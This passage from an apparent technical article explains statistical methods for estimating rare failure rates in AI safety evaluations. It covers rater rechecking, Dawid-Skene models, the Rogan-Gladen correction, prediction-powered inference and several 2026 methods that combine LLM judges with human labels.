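Webber and colleagues proposed double sampling instead. Ordinary reviewers label a large sample, an authority relabels a random part of it, and the analyst uses the differences to correct the totals. The authority has to check some positive and some negative labels, because each kind contains different mistakes.

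### Checking the labels again

Suppose one rater labels 13,300 unflagged outputs, of which one or two are unsafe. The rater recognises 90% of unsafe outputs and wrongly marks 1% of safe ones as unsafe. The next table compares five remedies. Four of them bring in new raters, who are assumed to have the same error rates and to make their mistakes independently. The expert is assumed to make no mistakes.

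| Remedy | Extra readings | False "unsafe" labels left, out of 133 | Mistakes that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same rater rereads every "unsafe" label | 134 | From 1 to 133 | Misunderstandings of the definition |
| Another rater rereads every "unsafe" label | 134 | About 1 | Missed failures and shared mistakes |
| Another rater rereads 1,000 "safe" labels | 1,000 | 133, plus about 10 new ones | All the original false positives |
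| Another rater labels everything and an expert settles disputes | 13,300, plus about 260 by the expert | About 1 | Mistakes that both raters make |
| Two more raters label everything and a statistical model combines the labels | 26,600 | Fewer than 1 | Mistakes that the raters share |

Rereading the "unsafe" labels gives by far the most benefit for the time spent. At a minute per output, the original labelling takes about 222 hours and the second reading of the 134 takes just over two. That speed is close to the industry average of 50 to 60 documents an hour that Oard and Webber cite for legal review. Reviewers in the 2006 Legal Track averaged only about 25 an hour, with large differences between topics. At their average speed, the original labelling would take about 540 hours and the second reading between five and six.

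One confirmation may not be enough for a pool this large. If each rater independently marks 1% of safe outputs as unsafe, two raters will both mark one in 10,000. Across the unflagged pool, about 99 safe outputs would then be wrongly counted as misses, alongside 81 of the 100 real misses. Requiring a third rater to agree would leave about one false miss and 73 real ones. Because each extra reading also loses some real failures, it is better to send disagreements to an expert than to discard them.

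But raters often make the same mistakes. If half of the 133 false positives are responses that would mislead almost anyone, the second reader will also mislabel about 67 of them. As with the judge's flags, the second reader should not be able to guess the earlier labels. Mixing in an equal number of outputs marked "safe" to hide them takes another 134 readings.

Rechecking a sample of "safe" labels for missed failures makes more sense for flagged outputs than for unflagged ones, where there are hardly any to find. The rater would miss 0.13 failures on average among the 13,300 unflagged outputs, and a random 1,000 of the "safe" labels would include a missed failure only about 1% of the time. If 15 of 100 flagged outputs are unsafe, the rater misses one or two, and another person can reread all the outputs labelled "safe" in about an hour and a half.

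Having the same person label outputs twice separates slips from settled opinions. A rater who marks 1% of safe outputs as unsafe through inattention will change the labels on about 2% of safe outputs on a second reading. A rater who has misunderstood the definition will repeat the same labels and appear perfectly consistent. Similarly, Norman and colleagues' model judge had near-perfect test–retest reliability despite a strong position bias.

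An expert can correct raters' misunderstandings only in the outputs that reach the expert. When two raters label everything, about 260 disputed outputs go to the expert, but the one safe output that both raters wrongly marked "unsafe" does not. With so few real failures in the audit, that one output can double the apparent number of misses. It therefore makes sense to send the expert every output that either rater marked "unsafe", which adds only two or three readings.

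### Inferring the correct labels from several raters

A statistical model can estimate how accurate each rater is without an expert. Alexander Dawid and Allan Skene published a widely used version in 1979. It treats the correct label as unknown and estimates the failure rate, sensitivities and specificities that best explain the pattern of votes.

Three raters and two labels give eight possible patterns of votes. Their frequencies must add up to 100%, so only seven of them are independent. The model has seven unknowns: one failure rate, plus a sensitivity and specificity for each rater. Three raters are therefore just enough. Two raters give only three independent frequencies for five unknowns, so many different combinations of error rates would fit the votes equally well.

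At low prevalence, the model's estimates can differ from a majority vote. About one in 10,000 outputs in the unflagged pool is unsafe. If two of three raters with the error rates above call an output from that pool unsafe, the probability that it is unsafe is only about 8%. If all three do, the probability is 99%. If a team settled labels by majority vote, most of the outputs it counted as failures would be safe.

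These probabilities are correct only if raters make mistakes independently. Suppose a random sample of 100,000 outputs contains 100 unsafe ones and another 100 safe ones that all three raters mistake for unsafe. About 73 of the unsafe outputs and all 100 of these safe ones receive three "unsafe" votes. Because their votes are identical, the model can't separate the two groups and would estimate a failure rate of about 0.2%, twice the true rate. Adding more raters with the same training would make the wrong estimate appear more certain.

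### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If a team knows how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, it can correct the failure rate without correcting individual labels. The judge's flagged share is the sum of its correct and false flags:

flagged share = failure rate × sensitivity + (1 − failure rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the failure rate gives the formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published for medical screening in 1978:

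failure rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The AIRBench validation gave the judge a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.837, and the judge flagged 0.63% of Gemma's responses in the main experiment. The corrected failure rate is

(0.0063 + 0.837 − 1) / (0.76 + 0.837 − 1) ≈ −0.26

or −26%. Sampling error does not explain the negative result. Even at the lower end of the confidence interval for the false-positive rate, 10% instead of 16.3%, the formula gives −14%.

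The judge's error rates on the validation sample therefore cannot apply to the main experiment, as the experiment's low flagged share already showed. Replacing the negative result with zero would hide this mismatch and suggest that Gemma never fails. A smaller mismatch is more dangerous because the formula then returns a believable number. In the table, the flagged share is fixed at 0.63% and the sensitivity at 0.76.

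| Assumed false-positive rate | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83% |
| 0.1% | 0.70% |
| 0.3% | 0.44% |
| 0.5% | 0.17% |
| 16.3% | −26% |

Changing the false-positive rate by half a percentage point changes the corrected failure rate by a factor of five. Sensitivity matters much less. With no false positives, raising sensitivity from 0.76 to 0.90 lowers the corrected rate from 0.83% to 0.70%.

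Measuring the judge's false-positive rate precisely enough for the correction can take more labels than measuring the failure rate directly. Suppose the true false-positive rate is 0.3%, which makes the failure rate 0.44%, and the team wants a half-width of 0.1 percentage points. It would have to label about 20,000 safe responses, even if it knew the judge's sensitivity exactly. It could get the same precision without the judge by having people label about 16,700 random responses.

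The formula also works for human raters, but the same difficulty applies. Raters who catch 90% of failures and wrongly mark 1% of safe outputs would call 1.009% of the unflagged pool unsafe. If the pool contained no failures, they would call 1.000% unsafe. To detect the difference, a team would need to know the raters' false-positive rate to within less than one in 10,000.

### How many human labels a judge can save

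Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating the two error rates separately. The team runs the judge on the whole pool and has people label a random sample. It then adds the judge's average error on that sample to the judge's rate:

failure rate = judge's rate in the pool + (people's rate − judge's rate in the labelled sample)

In the million-output example, the judge flags 0.59% of the pool. If people label 10,000 random outputs and call 10 of them unsafe, while the judge flags 59 of them, the correction is −0.49 percentage points and the estimated failure rate is 0.10%.

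This simple version of the estimate is right on average, but its precision depends on how often the judge and people disagree. They disagree on about 0.5% of outputs, five times the failure rate, so the team would need about five times as many human labels as it would without the judge. Giving the judge's correction a smaller weight solves this problem, and the best weight depends on how strongly the judge's labels correlate with people's.

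Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, calculated the most that any such method can save. For safe-or-unsafe labels and a random sample, they proved that no unbiased estimate can stretch the human labels by more than a factor of

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the correct ones. The largest possible saving is therefore a share ρ² of the human labels, however many outputs the judge reads.

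ρ² has the same formula as the kappa of two independent raters who both have the judge's error rates. So when kappa falls sharply at low prevalence, the number of human labels the judge can save does too. The table shows this for a judge that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 0.5% of safe outputs. The last two columns give the number of human labels needed to estimate the failure rate to within 20% of its value.

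| Failure rate | Largest saving | Labels without the judge | Labels with the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 84% | 860 | 140 |
| 1% | 58% | 9,500 | 4,000 |
| 0.1% | 14% | 96,000 | 83,000 |
| 0.01% | 2% | 960,000 | 945,000 |

Dorner and colleagues' simpler and better-known result is that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at most halve the number of human labels needed. In a safety evaluation, the model's "accuracy" is the share of its outputs that are safe, and the judge's is the share of outputs it labels correctly. The limit therefore applies whenever the judge makes mistakes at least as often as the model produces unsafe outputs, provided the judge is right at least half the time.

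When failures are rare, that applies even to some very good judges. The judge in the table is right about 99.5% of the time, but a model with a failure rate of 0.1% is safe 99.9% of the time. At a failure rate of 1%, the judge is slightly more accurate than the model and can save more than half of the labels. To do the same at 0.1%, the judge would have to wrongly flag fewer than about one in 1,400 safe outputs while catching 90% of failures.

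High agreement alone does not guarantee any saving. At a failure rate of 0.1%, a judge that flagged one output in 1,000 at random would agree with correct labels 99.8% of the time. The share it flagged would match the true failure rate, but its labels would contain no information about which outputs are unsafe.

In experiments on multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons, Dorner and colleagues found that judges usually saved less than half of the labels. Most exceptions came when a strong model judged a much weaker one. The limit also applies to cheap human labels. At a failure rate of 0.1%, crowd workers who catch 90% of failures and wrongly mark 1% of safe outputs could save at most 7% of the expert labels.

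The proof assumes that people label a random sample, so it does not cover designs that use the judge to choose which outputs people label. In the million-output example, sampling flagged and unflagged outputs at different rates reduced the number of labels needed from about 96,000 to 14,000. With random sampling, the judge could have reduced it by only 14%. At low failure rates, the judge is much more useful for choosing outputs to label than for adjusting the average afterwards.

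### Four methods from 2026

Four recent papers combine a small number of human labels with many judge labels. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, restrict the judge's possible error rates. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* gives a formula for how many outputs people should review. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* introduces evalstats, a free software package that applies prediction-powered inference. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, choose outputs for human review as the data arrive.

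| Source | Rates or samples studied | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Failure rates of 40–60% in the main simulations, with a side test at 1% and 2% | Mean squared error up to about 9% lower than rival methods, or 30% lower with separate groups |
| *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* | Worked examples with a chosen correlation between judge and people | 65 human reviews instead of 200, with ρ² of 0.7 and 2,000 judge labels |
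| *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* | Simulations with up to 1,000 judged items | Human labels worth about 1.6 times as many at ρ² of 0.4 |
| Gao and colleagues | Average labels between 0.50 and 0.62 | 10–25% fewer human labels than the strongest rival |

#### Restricting the judge's error rates

Shen and colleagues look for the failure rate, sensitivity and false-positive rate that make the human and judge labels jointly most probable. They allow only error rates inside a 75% interval calculated from the human-labelled sample. This restriction makes the estimate less variable but introduces some bias, so the limit for unbiased estimates does not strictly apply. The method assumes that the judge has the same error rates in the human-labelled sample as in the rest of the pool.

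The paper's side test simulated a failure rate of 1% and an excellent judge, with a sensitivity of 99% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Combining the judge's labels for 10,000 outputs with 100 human labels gave estimates that averaged 1.8%, with a root-mean-square error of about 7.7 percentage points. The human labels alone would have given an error of about 1.0 point. A few wildly wrong estimates among the 1,000 simulations could explain both the high average and the large error.

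One likely contributor is that 100 human labels contain no failure about 37% of the time. Those samples provide no information about the judge's sensitivity, so its central 75% interval runs from 12.5% to 87.5%, which excludes the true value of 99%. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that severe imbalance can leave too little information to estimate the judge's error rates. At a failure rate of 2%, the method's error was 1.2 points, slightly below the 1.4 points from 100 human labels alone.

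Their theory also shows that, at a failure rate of 1%, a small mistake in the assumed false-positive rate causes 99 times as much bias as an equal mistake in the assumed sensitivity. At 0.1%, it causes 999 times as much.

#### Planning human reviews in two stages

In the design from *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, the judge rates all N outputs and people review each one with a known probability π. If n* is the number of human reviews the team would need without a judge, the two-stage design matches their precision when

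N / n* = 1 + (1 − ρ²)(1 − π) / π

For n* = 200, N = 2,000 and ρ² = 0.7, π is 1/31, so people review about 65 outputs. As N grows, the number of reviews approaches n*(1 − ρ²) and never falls below it.

The formula still holds at a failure rate of 0.1%, but the judge reduces human review very little. In the million-output example, the judge's ρ² is 0.14, so people still have to review at least 86% of n*. The team also needs to estimate ρ² from a pilot study, and a random pilot of 200 outputs would usually contain no failures to use for this.

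#### Prediction-powered inference in evalstats

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* advises teams to collect at least 30 random human labels and keep them separate from any data used to tune the judge. It also recommends looking for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and ignoring a judge below about 0.2. By the 0.2 cutoff, a judge that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags only 0.5% of safe outputs is not worth using when the failure rate is 0.1%.

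Thirty labels are also far too few for the correction to work. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, people and this judge would agree on all 30 outputs about 86% of the time. The simple version of the method would then make no correction and report the judge's rate of 0.59%, almost six times the true rate. With a million judged outputs, the interval would run only from about 0.57% to 0.60%. Even with 200 labels, people and the judge would agree on every output in 36% of audits.

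The paper acknowledges this problem and suggests adding two invented cases to the labelled set, one false positive and one false negative. With 30 real labels, the interval would then have a half-width of nearly nine percentage points. This interval reflects the uncertainty from 30 labels more fairly, but it is too wide to be useful for a rare failure.

The paper still makes a good case for correcting judge scores when failures are common enough to estimate the correction. In one simulated setting, a judge had a kappa of 0.81 with people, but tests on its uncorrected labels found nonexistent differences about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

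#### Choosing outputs as the data arrive

Gao and colleagues send each output to a person with a probability that depends on how uncertain the human label is, given the judges' scores and other available information. They estimate this uncertainty from earlier human labels, keep every output's chance of review above a minimum, and weight each new label by the inverse of its selection probability. The resulting intervals stay valid however often the team checks them, so the team can stop labelling as soon as the estimate is precise enough.

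On a collection of news headlines, 55% of which were misinformation, the method needed 616 human labels for an interval ten percentage points wide, while the strongest competing method needed 742. In simulations, choosing outputs that several judges disagreed about worked much worse than choosing at random. Judges can disagree about outputs that people find easy and agree about ones that people find hard.

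In principle, this approach suits rare failures better because it concentrates human labels where they provide the most information, but learning where that is would be difficult. The method starts to adapt after 30 labels, and at a failure rate of 0.1% those would contain no failure 97% of the time. Until one appears, the labels give no reason to prefer flagged outputs to unflagged ones. A team could instead start with different sampling rates for the two groups, but these experiments don't show that the savings carry over to failure rates of 1% or below.

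#### When the human labels are wrong

All four methods treat human labels as correct, and Gao and colleagues name noisy labels as a problem for future work. If raters catch 90% of failures and wrongly mark 1% of safe outputs as failures, a pool with a true failure rate of 0.1% has an apparent rate of about 1.1%. More labels would only narrow the interval around 1.1%.

False positives would also make adaptive sampling assign too many labels to unflagged outputs. In the million-output example, the best division for estimating the failure rate gives these outputs about 82% of the labels. With a 1% human false-positive rate, they appear to contain 100 times as many failures, and their share of the labels rises to about 98%, even though most of the failures found there would be false positives.

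Having a second rater confirm every "unsafe" label before calculating the failure rate removes most of this error. If both raters have the same error rates and make their mistakes independently, the apparent failure rate falls from 1.1% to 0.09%. The second rater has to read only about one output in 90.
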